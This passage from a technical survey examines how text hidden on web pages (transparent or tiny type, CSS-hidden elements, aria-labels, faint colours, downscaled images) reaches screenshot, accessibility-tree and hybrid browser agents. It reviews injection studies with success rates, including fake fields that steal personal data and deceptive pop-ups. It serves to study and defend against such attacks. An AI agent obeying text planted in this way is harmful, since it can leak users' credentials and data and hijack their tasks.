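*Not an A11y* (2026) explains that many phone agents similarly read Android's accessibility tree because it is cheaper and more reliable than screenshots alone. That tree can contain text from notifications, calendar entries and web pages, as well as hidden interface elements. Android has its own rules, so the results for the kettle page don't carry over directly.

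### An attack on an agent that reads the tree

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) tested what text planted in the accessibility tree can do. The tests used BrowserGym, an open-source framework that puts the accessibility tree into the model's prompt along with the user's goal and a list of available actions. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

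The team used an automated search, rather than writing instructions in ordinary language, to find strings of text, called triggers, that made a chosen action as likely as possible. They did this for five real websites, with a different action for each. For example, the triggers were meant to make the agent click an advertisement on a brewery-tour site, close the tab on Google Translate, and refuse the task on a chess site because it would be cheating.

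The team optimised each trigger across 25 user goals so that it would work for more than one request, then tested it on 200 goals for the same site. A trial counted as a success if the model's reply made BrowserGym carry out the chosen action. The lowest success rate was 83%, on the brewery-tour site.

The triggers worked less well when the user's request pointed to one obvious action, such as clicking a particular logo. Some triggers also failed because the model began by explaining its reasoning, as BrowserGym's prompt encourages it to do, and never got to the planted action.

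In a harder test, a single trigger had to work on login pages it had not been optimised for. The team added a pop-up to copies of real login pages, to represent a malicious browser extension, and tried to make the agent send the user's details to someone else. The agent sent both the username and the password on seven of the eight pages used to optimise the trigger, but on only three of eleven new pages. It sent at least one on six of the new pages (55%).

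The triggers from the five websites did not work when Johnson and colleagues tried them on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They suggest that searching across several models at once could produce triggers that transfer to other models, but they did not test this. The 83% figure therefore applies to attacks tailored to one small model, and is weak evidence of how a current commercial agent would respond to the same text.

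It also contains little information about hiding text. To build a trigger, the team split a finished prompt at some point within the page's text and inserted the trigger there. In effect, they assumed that the text reaches the model and measured whether the model complies. They did not compare hiding methods or test an agent that works from screenshots.

Johnson and colleagues suggest hiding a trigger in a link's address, in transparent text, or in an element hidden with CSS. Under W3C's rules, transparent text stays in the tree. A link's address reaches the model only if the software prints addresses, as in the forum example. Hiding an element with CSS could mean moving it off the screen, which leaves it in the tree, or using `display:none`, which removes it unless another element references its text.

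## What an agent looking at screenshots receives

A screenshot contains only what the browser has painted, so it lacks most of the hidden words that reach an agent through the HTML or the accessibility tree. On the kettle page, eight of the eleven marker words are not legible in the screenshot. The other three are CACTUS, which is part of the product photo; SPARROW, in fine print; and THISTLE, which is so faint that most people miss it. Whether a model can read SPARROW and THISTLE depends on the size and contrast of the letters and on how the software processes the image before the model receives it.

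### Agents that rely on screenshots

Google's computer-use tool, one of OpenAI's two toolsets and many phone agents rely on screenshots. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five popular open-source phone agents. Four of them (AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and Open-AutoGLM) perceive the phone only through screenshots. The fifth, MobA, also receives a description of the app's structure.

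Other agents work mainly from screenshots but use the page's code for particular jobs. SeeAct, a research agent that *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used as a test target, chooses its next action from the screenshot and then uses the HTML to find the right element. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that can request up to 600 characters of page text near a label. Its prompt allows this only for checking a value the model has already read in the image, but hidden text near the label might still reach the model this way.

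### Text that leaves no trace in the image

To a model, a screenshot is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Text can reach the model only if it changes some of those values. When a browser draws text over a background, it works out each value roughly like this:

result = α × text + (1 − α) × background

Here α is the text's opacity, from 0 to 1. LANTERN has an opacity of 0, so the result is the background. MAGPIE's letters and background both have the value 255, so the result is 255 at any opacity. ORCHID would change some pixels, but the browser paints an opaque banner over it, so only the banner's colours remain.

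The browser never paints QUARTZ, WALRUS or VIOLIN, and TURNIP lies outside the screenshot. The gaps left by WALRUS, LANTERN and MAGPIE show at most that something takes up space there. In all seven cases the screenshot contains no information about which word is on the page, so even a model with better vision couldn't read it.

*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) tests whether each element of a screen shows up in a screenshot by hiding the elements one at a time and checking whether the image changes. On 240 app screens with 10,571 elements, hiding ten of them changed nothing. Hiding another 79, all low-contrast text, changed the image only faintly. The same check would work on a web page, although a change in the pixels doesn't prove that a model can read the text.

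A screenshot shows the page at one moment, and hidden text can appear later. Selecting all the text on the kettle page puts a coloured highlight behind it, which makes MAGPIE's white letters visible. A script may reveal a `display:none` panel after a click. The agent in *WebFovea* can move the mouse over charts and maps because some values appear only in tooltips. Hovering would reveal a `title` attribute but not VIOLIN, because browsers don't show an `aria-label` as a tooltip. The image usually doesn't show a link's destination either.

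Khodayari and colleagues found that the most common way of hiding text on real pages is to give it a colour similar to the background. Their count for this method includes both exact matches and text that is merely faint, so it doesn't show how many of these injections a screenshot-based agent could read. The next three most common methods, covering the text, moving it out of view and shrinking it to a pixel or less, leave nothing readable in a screenshot.

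The image also contains text that the page's code lacks. CACTUS is one example. *WebFovea* describes another, in which sites disguise numbers with custom fonts. The DOM contains rarely used characters that the font draws as digits, so a text extractor gets nonsense while the screenshot shows the real number. On one site the disguise affected only 3.5% of a line, but that part was the value the agent needed.

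### One screenful or the whole page

A screenshot of the browser window shows only the part of the page in view, so the agent has to scroll to see the rest. One tool in *WebFovea* works like the browser's find command and scrolls the next match into view. It never returns the text, so the model still has to read it from the screenshot.

The software can instead have the browser capture the full page as one tall image, which includes everything a person could reach by scrolling down. It doesn't include TURNIP, because the image starts at the page's top left corner and TURNIP lies beyond it. The other hidden words are missing for the same reasons as before.

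A drawback of screenshots is that some services shrink large ones before the model receives them. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) describes how four services handle large images. Recent Claude models shrink an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits within 4,784 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Google doesn't publish a pixel limit for Gemini, but at the default setting the service appears to shrink large images to a long side of about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels. The two OpenAI models in the study receive images at full size by default, but the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The open model Qwen3.8-27B has a limit of 16,384 tokens, each also covering 32 by 32 pixels.

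None of these default rules would shrink an ordinary window of 1280 by 800 pixels. But suppose a long list of reviews makes the kettle page 8,000 pixels tall, and the agent's software sends the whole page as one image. Claude's rule would multiply every length by 2,576 ÷ 8,000, or 0.322. The image would shrink from 1,280 to 412 pixels wide, and capitals 12 pixels tall, about the size in ordinary body text, would shrink to about 3.9 pixels.

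The same page fares quite differently on the other services:

| Service at its default setting | What happens to the 1280 × 8000 image | 12-pixel capitals become | SPARROW's 6-pixel capitals become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Shrunk to 2,576 pixels tall | 3.9 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| Older Claude models | Shrunk to 1,568 pixels tall | 2.4 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash | Shrunk to an estimated 2,300–2,600 pixels tall | 3.5–3.9 pixels | 1.7–2.0 pixels |
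| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | Kept whole (10,000 patches) | 12 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Kept whole (10,000 tokens) | 12 pixels | 6 pixels |

The Gemini row is the least certain because Vohra and Xu based their estimate on landscape images. Agent software may also shrink the screenshot before sending it. *WebFovea* limits its screenshots to 1440 by 810 pixels so that the service won't resize them again.

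A phone screenshot is a full rectangle, so it can include areas that many phones hide from the user with rounded corners and a camera hole. On the Google Pixel 4, Zhang, Xie and colleagues calculated that the hidden strip 12 pixels below the top edge is about 78 pixels wide, enough for a short command. All five agents could read text in these corners. The attack needs a malicious app that can draw over the whole screen, so an ordinary web page couldn't easily copy it.

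### How small the letters can be

Vohra and Xu also measured how small text can get before models can no longer read it. They showed seven models random five-character codes, each printed in black on a small white label, and marked each label with a thick red ring so the models didn't have to search for it. They tested ten cap heights (the height of a capital letter) from 4 to 128 pixels on four plain backgrounds. They defined a model's readable size as the cap height at which it reads half the codes exactly.

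On the smallest background, 1,024 pixels wide, every model's readable size was 6 pixels or less. On the largest, 8000 by 6000 pixels, the default settings gave these results:

| Model | Readable cap height, 1,024 pixels wide | Readable cap height, 8,000 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 13.7 |
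| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 15.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | Image rejected |
| GPT-6 Luna | Between 4 and 6 | Image rejected |

For Claude, shrinking explains most of the difference. The team also tested the stricter limits that older Claude models use, and the normal limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels along each side of a large image. If shrinking were the only cause, the stricter limits should raise the readable size on the largest background by the same factor. It rose by a factor of 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. Qwen's readable size, by contrast, rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels even on backgrounds that the service left at full size, so large images seem to be harder for Qwen to read even without shrinking.

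According to these results, ordinary body text on the long kettle page is about the smallest that Claude can read. In the image the model received, Sonnet's readable size was between roughly 3.3 and 4.4 pixels, depending on the background, and Haiku's was between 4.0 and 4.8. Sonnet might or might not be able to read capitals of 3.9 pixels, and they would be slightly too small for Haiku. Neither would be able to read SPARROW, at 1.9 pixels. That is close to half their readable sizes, and no model read any code at less than half its readable size.

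SPARROW's capitals are still 6 pixels high in a screenshot of the window, so most recent models should be able to read the word. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports similar results from 50 computer-generated eye charts. Most of the models tested through commercial services, and all the Qwen models, read at least 90% of characters correctly down to a height of about 5 pixels. Older models needed larger letters, 6.3 pixels for GPT-5 and 7.2 for GPT-4o. At 4 pixels, even GPT-6 Astra read only 27% of characters correctly.

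Planted instructions stop working at about the same size. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) put 1,000 harmful requests into images, in font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, and sent them to four models. Almost none succeeded at 6 pixels. Capitals are usually about 70% of the font size, so at that size they were only around 4 pixels tall.

Text in photographs has to be larger. When Tang and Shin used video frames of real packaging, books and signs, accuracy began to fall when text shrank to about 20 pixels tall, because of blur, distance and awkward angles. CACTUS was added to the product photo digitally, so its letters are sharp and the lower limit is more relevant.

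Vision agents can therefore read fine print in a full-size screenshot, down to capitals about 5 pixels tall, which people can often read too if they look closely. They can't read one-pixel type like PEBBLE, which has capitals less than a pixel tall. A capital E needs about five rows of pixels to be clear, because it has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them. At PEBBLE's size the letters merge into specks or, as *PhantomLint* (2025) notes in a study of hidden prompts in documents, something like a short line.

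Some agents can recover small text by zooming in. Vohra and Xu asked models 601 questions about small details in large photos. Cutting each photo into up to nine tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. Another method, which needs less processing, did about as well: the model names the region it needs and then receives that region from the original image. If an agent's software works this way, it could still read SPARROW on the long kettle page, but not PEBBLE, because the original screenshot never contained its letters. The browser's own zoom would redraw the text larger, but on an ordinary display PEBBLE's capitals would be only about 3.5 pixels tall even at Chrome's maximum of 500%.

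Models don't always indicate when they have missed something. On the printed codes, all seven models usually reported when the text was too small. The photo questions offered several plausible answers, and the Gemini models often guessed. When the tiles had shown the right answer and the full photo had not, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% and 48% of cases, compared with 5% and 9% for the Claude models.

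### How faint the letters can be

The usual measure of contrast comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard that site developers follow for disabled users:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the luminance (brightness) of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour's luminance is 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B, where R, G and B are its red, green and blue values converted to a linear scale of light. The ratio runs from 1, for equal luminance, to 21, for black on white.

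Suppose the word THISTLE appears in a very pale grey, with all three RGB values at 243, on a white background of 255. The grey has a luminance of about 0.896, so the contrast ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.946, or about 1.11. The WCAG minimum for body text is 4.5, which on white requires a grey with values of about 118 or lower.

The formula ignores hue, so a blue and a yellow of equal luminance have a ratio of 1, but a model receives all three colour values. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, described an attack that used such a pair against Comet, a Perplexity AI browser that competes with Brave's own. Comet's assistant let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The Brave team put instructions in faint light blue text on a yellow background, and when a user took a screenshot, the assistant read the instructions and acted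 on them.

Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Its timeline doesn't mention a fix. The post describes a demonstration but doesn't give a success rate, the exact colours, or a test of whether people could see the text. Comet's code is closed, so Brave couldn't tell whether the model had read the image itself or received the words from a separate text-recognition program.

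Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested faint text more systematically on phones. They displayed the sentence "This is a line of text" over a phone's screen at five opacities between 2% and 20%, and had six models read it 20 times at each. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time. The weakest result was 18 out of 20, for a small phone model at 2%. If the text was black on a white background, 2% opacity would make it about 5 levels out of 255 darker than the background, a contrast ratio of about 1.04. The study didn't find the opacity at which the models fail, because they could still read the faintest text tested.

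It didn't test people either. Zhang, Xie and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that text below about 5% opacity is invisible under normal conditions. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) did test people, using text 12 levels from its background, which is the same difference as THISTLE's and close to that of black text at 5% opacity on white. The researchers showed screenshots of an app to 186 people and had nine others use the app on their own phones. Nobody noticed the text unprompted. Once the 186 knew where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see it, and about 21.5% could see it only after turning up the brightness or zooming in. The rest could presumably see it without help, so such text is easy to overlook but not invisible.

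The same faint text did influence agents. AppAgent, which relies on screenshots, clicked the attacker's decoy button in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. These figures count clicks, not correct readings of the text, and the decoy, placed behind the phone's camera hole, was clearly visible in the screenshot. Smaller models often ignored the faint text. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the software had shrunk or compressed the image more heavily.

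Shrinking makes faint text fainter because it averages neighbouring pixels. In the Claude example, a stroke of THISTLE that is one pixel wide and 12 levels darker than the page would be only about 4 levels darker after shrinking. Faint letters therefore need to be larger than dark ones. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) limited the colour change to 8 levels out of 255 and repeated the planted text up to eight times in each image. The best success rate was 7.4% at font size 10 and 37.6% at size 30. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) also found that planted text failed below a certain size, and that low-contrast colouring gave inconsistent results. Both studies placed text on pictures and measured whether the model followed the planted instructions, which is harder to achieve than getting it to read a sentence on a phone screen.

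*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately four older open models read single words in various shades of grey. Accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of contrast, and where that range lay depended on the model and the font size. One model might therefore read THISTLE easily while another misses it completely. This also helps reconcile the phone results with *RADAR* (2026), an evaluation of how well agents can use online services, which lists low contrast among the problems for agents working from screenshots.

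No published study appears to have measured the contrast at which current models and people can no longer read the same text. The nearest comparison, *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), used patches of visual noise. It tested whether eight open models could see patterns ranging from coarse to fine at many levels of contrast, and compared their answers with a standard curve for human vision. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, some were more sensitive to fine ones, and none matched the human curve in both shape and scale. The answers also changed with the wording of the question. These results are a poor basis for setting a contrast threshold for reading text.

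The following results for the kettle page take both size and contrast into account. They assume that THISTLE has 12-pixel capitals and that all the markers except TURNIP are in the first screenful.

| Marker word | Screenshot of the window, 1280 × 800 | Whole page in one image, 1280 × 8000 |
|---|---|---|
| QUARTZ, WALRUS, LANTERN, TURNIP, MAGPIE, ORCHID, VIOLIN | Not in the image | Not in the image |
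| PEBBLE (one-pixel type) | Specks, not readable | Not readable |
| THISTLE (nearly background colour) | Probably readable by large recent models | Probably lost on Claude and Gemini; may survive on OpenAI |
| SPARROW (6-pixel capitals) | Readable by most recent models | Lost on Claude and Gemini; borderline on OpenAI; probably lost on Qwen |
| CACTUS (in the photo) | Readable | Readable if its capitals are about 15 pixels tall or more |

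### Text that people can read and models miss

Some text is easy for people to read but very hard for models. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested a typeface that combines two messages, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading behind them. They showed 300 images of it to ten people and six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read the shaded message correctly 96.3% of the time, while no model got above 1%. The models read the outlined message well, but telling them there was a second one hardly helped, and they usually made up something unrelated to the shaded text.

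Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, found a similar gap with cut-up or overlaid text. They split eight-letter English words in half and printed the halves on top of each other, one in red and one in green. They also cut Chinese characters apart and joined pieces of different characters. Ten people read everything correctly. The best model, GPT-5, got no more than 20% of the English words, and no model got more than about 5% of the Chinese idioms. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but İncidelen and colleagues' results show that the problem persisted in 2026.

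Few web pages use lettering like this, but İncidelen and colleagues point out that watermarks and stamps also place one text over another. If a shop prints "display model" in soft grey letters across its kettle photo, a shopper may see it immediately while the agent reads only the sharper text on top.

Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels reversed the result. The thin outlines disappeared, and the models read the shaded message 93.7% to 100% of the time. Attackers can exploit the same step in real products by preparing an image whose message becomes legible only after the software shrinks it. An image can also influence a model without containing any letters. WebInject makes calculated changes to pixels across the whole screen, while the attack by Dai and colleagues confines such changes to an area the size of an advert.

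## What changes when an agent receives both

A hybrid agent is exposed to every hiding method that gets text into either of its inputs. On the kettle page, a full-sized screenshot supplies CACTUS, SPARROW and, for large recent models, probably THISTLE. The text that comes with the screenshot can add anything from one more word to all the other eight:

| Text input alongside the screenshot | Marker words that reach the agent | Words that don't |
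|---|---|---|
| Complete HTML | 11 | None |
| Text extractor that ignores CSS | 10 | VIOLIN |
| Accessibility tree | 9 | QUARTZ, WALRUS |
| `innerText` | 8 | QUARTZ, WALRUS, VIOLIN |
| Browser Use's newer element list | 6 | QUARTZ, WALRUS, LANTERN, TURNIP, probably ORCHID |
| List of controls with only their roles and labels | 4 | All except CACTUS, SPARROW, THISTLE and VIOLIN |

Shapira and colleagues say that hybrid designs broaden the attack surface because they give the agent more ways to perceive the page. The table applies to agents whose model reads both inputs together. Some agents instead split each action into steps that receive different inputs, and hidden text can directly affect only the steps that receive it.

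### SeeAct and the EIA attack

SeeAct, the research agent mentioned earlier, divides each action into two steps:

description = π₁(screenshot, task, earlier actions)

action = π₂(screenshot, HTML, description, task, earlier actions)

In the first step, the model looks at the screenshot and describes what to do next, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. In the second, it picks the matching element from a list of options that the software takes from the HTML. Text that exists only in the HTML can affect which element the model picks, but not the description.

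In *EIA* (short for "environmental injection attack"), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do with each step. The attacker controls some of the page's code, for example through a compromised software library, but doesn't know the user's task. They took 177 action steps from Mind2Web, a public collection of tasks on real websites. Each action step involved personal data, such as a name, an email address or a card number.

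The attack added a fake field to saved copies of the pages in one of two ways. Form injection created a new form, with the planted instruction either in its text or in an `aria-label`. Mirror injection copied the real field and put the instruction in an extra attribute such as `aria-label`. Both had an opacity of zero by default. In the full design, a script waits until the agent has stopped typing for a second, sends off the typed text, then deletes the fake field so the agent can continue the user's task.

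An attack succeeded if the agent chose the fake field and typed the correct personal data into it. Against GPT-4V, the strongest of the three models, the most effective position for a mirrored field was just above the real one, where attacks succeeded in 70% of steps. A mirrored field at the very bottom of the page succeeded in only 4% of steps. The average success rate against GPT-4V over all eight positions was 38% for mirrored fields and about 45% for forms.

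The weaker models leaked less, partly because they were worse at the task. LLaVA-Mistral-7B, whose highest leak rate was 16%, completed only 10% of the steps correctly without an attack, compared with 78% for GPT-4V.

The team also tried to capture the user's whole request, which can reveal much more than a single field. A flight booking request, for instance, contains the dates and route as well as an email address. This failed every time with fully transparent text, for all three models and in every position. The agents sometimes chose the fake field, but they didn't type the request into it. In the first step, the agent saw an ordinary page and described an ordinary action, such as entering a name. In the second step, it followed that description when deciding what to type.

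Liao and colleagues then raised the opacity to 0.2, so the planted text appeared faintly in the screenshot. GPT-4V now typed the whole request in up to 16% of steps, while the other two models stayed at zero. The HTML contained the instruction at both opacities, so the faint text in the image must have caused the increase.

Black text at an opacity of 0.2 is much easier to see than THISTLE. On a white page it would be light grey, with RGB values of 204 and a contrast ratio of about 1.6, compared with 1.11 for THISTLE. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the change is visible but point out that a user might miss it at the bottom of a long page.

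Automatically placing fully transparent fields sometimes left an odd white gap. The attack captured personal data on four of five pages where the fake field blended in almost perfectly.

The 70% figure is a poor guide to current agents. The experiment tested single steps on saved pages, not whole tasks on live sites, and it used models from 2024 or earlier. Some current software, such as Browser Use's newer code, would remove the fake fields.

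The failure to capture whole requests depended on a step that never received the HTML. Many hybrid agents now give a single model the screenshot and the page's structure in the same request, so that failure is an equally poor guide to how they would behave. Hidden text could affect both what these agents type and where they type it.

### When the same message arrives twice

Planted text can also be visible on the screen and have a hidden copy in the page's structure. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) measured how much the hidden copy adds to the attack. Their hybrid agents received an accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered marks on its elements. The malicious pop-up was always visible, and its alternative text in the tree either repeated the pop-up's message or was empty.

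| Test environment and model | Steps in which the agent clicked, with the hidden copy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks), GPT-4 Turbo | 91.8% | 68.1% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks), GPT-4o | 62.1% | 42.9% |

The hidden copy therefore added about 24 percentage points in one environment and 19 in the other. It doesn't always help the attacker. When the pop-up was a fake virus warning, the OSWorld agent that worked from screenshots alone clicked it in 90% of steps, compared with 58.3% for the hybrid agent. Zhang, Yu and Yang suggest that safety training on text made the model less likely to click when it also received the written copy.

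The numbered marks also made pop-ups easier for the agent to click. A pop-up with only the instruction "click here" worked in 11.3% of steps on the screenshot agent and 72.8% on the hybrid. The screenshot agent had to work out the pop-up's coordinates, while the hybrid could choose a number. These models are from 2024, and newer ones are better at finding things on a screen, so the difference has probably shrunk.

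Adding a screenshot to a tree that already contains the planted text may change little. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of a calendar site. The attack succeeded in 9 of 104 trials (8.7%) with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with both inputs. These samples are too small to rule out a real difference of several points in either direction. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when only one input contains the text, because the tree contained it in both cases.

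### When the two inputs disagree

The button on the kettle page is labelled "VIOLIN" in the accessibility tree and "Add to basket" on the screen. A hybrid agent receives both labels and has to reconcile them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, tested which input models follow when the two differ. They took 120 pieces of text from real web pages and replaced each one in the page's structure with other words from the page, leaving the screenshot unchanged. They then asked seven models what the screen showed. With the screenshot alone, the models were right 85–93% of the time. With both inputs, the models gave the false answer from the structure in 41–79% of cases, and the newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.4, did so in 55%. Two people who received both inputs for a similar set of questions followed the structure 3% of the time.

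The models could evidently read the screen, but they often followed the page structure instead. In one open model, blanking out only the words of the false value in the input changed the answer to what the screen showed in 63% of the cases where the model had followed the structure. Blanking out the same number of random words did so in 3%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also collected unedited mismatches from 38 live websites, and the result was very different for the kind on the kettle page. When an `aria-label` or `title` attribute described an element in different words from its visible text, four open models followed the attribute in at most 8% of cases. They followed the structure in 38–88% of cases when it contained an outdated value of the same item, such as a clock or share price that had changed before the screenshot. A model asked what the button says would therefore probably answer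 "Add to basket", but it would be more likely to get the price wrong if the structure had an old one.

Models can also mistake hidden elements for visible ones. The study used 114 elements that phone apps listed in their structure but that two human checkers judged not to be on the screen. Three of the four open models classified the elements as visible in 75–99% of cases, and the fourth did so in 19%. Asking a hybrid agent whether it can see LANTERN is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether people can.

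These tests show that a model can take its information about a page from the structure even when the screenshot is clear. They don't measure how often a model would follow instructions in hidden text, because the structure in every test contained a wrong fact rather than an instruction.

The way an agent expresses its actions matters as well. Using one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the team changed only the format in which it named its target, again with false text in the structure:

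| How the agent names its target | Cases in which it followed the structure |
|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 11% |
| Element ID | 64% |
| Number in a list | 90% |
| Text label | 98% |

An agent that has to answer with a label or list number has to go back to the text, even if it also sees the screenshot. Clicking by coordinates helped when the visible element was still there to click, but not when researchers added an element that existed only in the page structure. The same model then acted on the invisible element in 84% of cases, and another model, OS-Atlas, did so every time. Both models had received the structure as well as the screenshot, so clicking by coordinates doesn't make an agent screenshot-based.

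### Link destinations

Sometimes the hidden text would help the agent. A screenshot usually doesn't show where a button leads, so an attacker can put a harmless-looking label on a link to a malicious site.

AdaptiveVPI, the test collection that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues published in November 2026, is built around pop-ups whose button destinations are in the HTML but not in the screenshot. It has 180 pages for screenshot-based agents and 180 for hybrids. Each set combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three outcomes. The pop-ups look like routine notices about an expired session, a security check or a browser permission. Their buttons lead to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a fake permission page.

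A trial counted as a compromise if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the sign-in form or granted the permission before a defence intervened. The attackers' software could rewrite each pop-up over up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. The compromise rate averaged 91.87% across ten defences for screenshot-based agents and 91.99% across eleven for hybrids. With no defence in place, the original pop-ups had compromised screenshot-based agents in 92.0% of trials and hybrids in 89.3%.

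These nearly identical averages don't show that the two designs are equally exposed to hidden text, because the persuasive part of the attack was a visible pop-up. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues specify that in the hybrid set-up the injected text was visible only in the screenshot, so both agents received it in the same way. They didn't test transparent, off-screen or covered instructions. If they had added LANTERN to the pages, it would have reached a hybrid that received the accessibility tree, but not the screenshot-based agent.

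Individual defences also affected the two designs differently, which the averages don't show. One defence, which adds examples of cautious reasoning to the prompt, brought the rate down to 69.8% for the screenshot-based agent but left it at 95.2% for the hybrid. Another, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, worked better for the hybrid, with a rate of 74.1% compared with 88.3% for the screenshot-based agent. These differences are hard to attribute to the inputs, because the window sizes and sign-in layouts also differed between the two agents. All the main results also come from one fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

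A hybrid agent also may not know where a link goes. The element list in the study left out addresses. An agent whose tree includes them, as the forum tree in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* does, could notice that a "Sign in" button leads to an unfamiliar site before clicking it. But addresses can also contain planted words, so developers have to weigh that risk against the benefit of showing the agent where links lead.

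### Products that switch between inputs

Current products often let the model choose its input as it works. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives developers 27 tools that are on by default. Separate tools take a screenshot, enlarge part of it, return the accessibility tree, return the page's text, and search for elements that match a description. Claude can click by coordinates or by reference to an element in the tree.

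Anthropic recommends reading the tree before taking a screenshot, because the tree often uses fewer tokens and gives Claude elements it can act on immediately. Screenshots are for layout, images and content that the tree doesn't describe, such as an interface that a script draws as pixels. The choice therefore depends partly on how the author built the page.

An agent that starts with a screenshot could collect the kettle page's marker words in four calls:

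| Call | New marker words |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | CACTUS, SPARROW, probably THISTLE |
| Accessibility tree, default setting | LANTERN, MAGPIE, PEBBLE, ORCHID, VIOLIN |
| Page text | TURNIP |
| JavaScript that reads `textContent` | QUARTZ, WALRUS |

The last call isn't possible by default, because Anthropic leaves the JavaScript tool off to limit what a manipulated page could make Claude do. But the first three calls collect nine of the eleven words, and if these stay in the agent's history, they may still influence a later click based on a new screenshot.

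The table assumes that the developer takes the tree from the browser, leaves out whatever is outside the window and gets the page text with `innerText`. Other developers could get different results from the same toolset. According to the documentation, the tree and text tools return "visible" elements and text, but the developer writes the code that decides what is visible. Existing visibility checks, such as Puppeteer's and Browser Use's, differ.

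Some text reaches Claude without any of these page-reading calls. When the developer's software reports a change in the open tabs, the service can add every tab's title and address to the next text result. A title can be up to 4,096 characters, but a browser tab shows only the first few words. Two more optional tools pass on the browser's error messages and network requests, which a page can fill with text that never appears on screen.

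In January 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* described an agent that saw pages through screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's later browser, ChatGPT Atlas, also used the labels and roles written for screen readers, according to the *Publishers and developers FAQ*. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*).

OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes three set-ups for developers who build on the company's models. In the first, a built-in loop sends the model a new screenshot after each group of actions. The second connects the model to the developer's existing browser tools, such as Playwright. In the third, the model writes and runs short scripts, and can switch between looking at screenshots and inspecting the DOM. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 specifically for this third set-up.

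If the model writes scripts during the task, the hidden text that reaches the agent can depend on whether a script reads `innerText` or `textContent`. Testing the product once wouldn't establish which text reaches the agent, because the model might write a different script the next time.

A user and an agent can see the same page without receiving the same text, as the kettle page shows. That caveat applies to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, which says that users and ChatGPT "can see the same page".

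Websites can also offer tools directly to ChatGPT in this browser, for example to update a shopping cart. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that these tools may provide functions that aren't otherwise on the page, and lists prompt injection among the risks. The model presumably needs a description of a tool to use it, and the tool may return text. Comparing the page's HTML with a screenshot might not reveal the description or the returned text.

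## How often agents follow or notice text that reaches them

Instructions planted on real websites rarely work. In two large studies, injections collected from the open web succeeded in about 4% of trials or fewer on average, even in the view where they worked best. The rate is much higher if an attacker can rewrite the text after each failure, and it also varies with the model, the user's task and probably the view.

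### Real injections in four views

Khodayari and colleagues removed duplicate injections, chose 100 of the rest at random, and kept each with the page it came from. They asked all 13 models to summarise every page in each of four views, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4.

In the full collection, 99% of the injections are direct instructions to the model to drop its current task, and the most common template is a request to return random numbers. A model that followed one would usually have spoiled a summary rather than leaked anyone's data.

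| View | What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words left after BeautifulSoup removed the tags | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A text version of the accessibility tree | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | Tags, attributes, scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The HTML plus the HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

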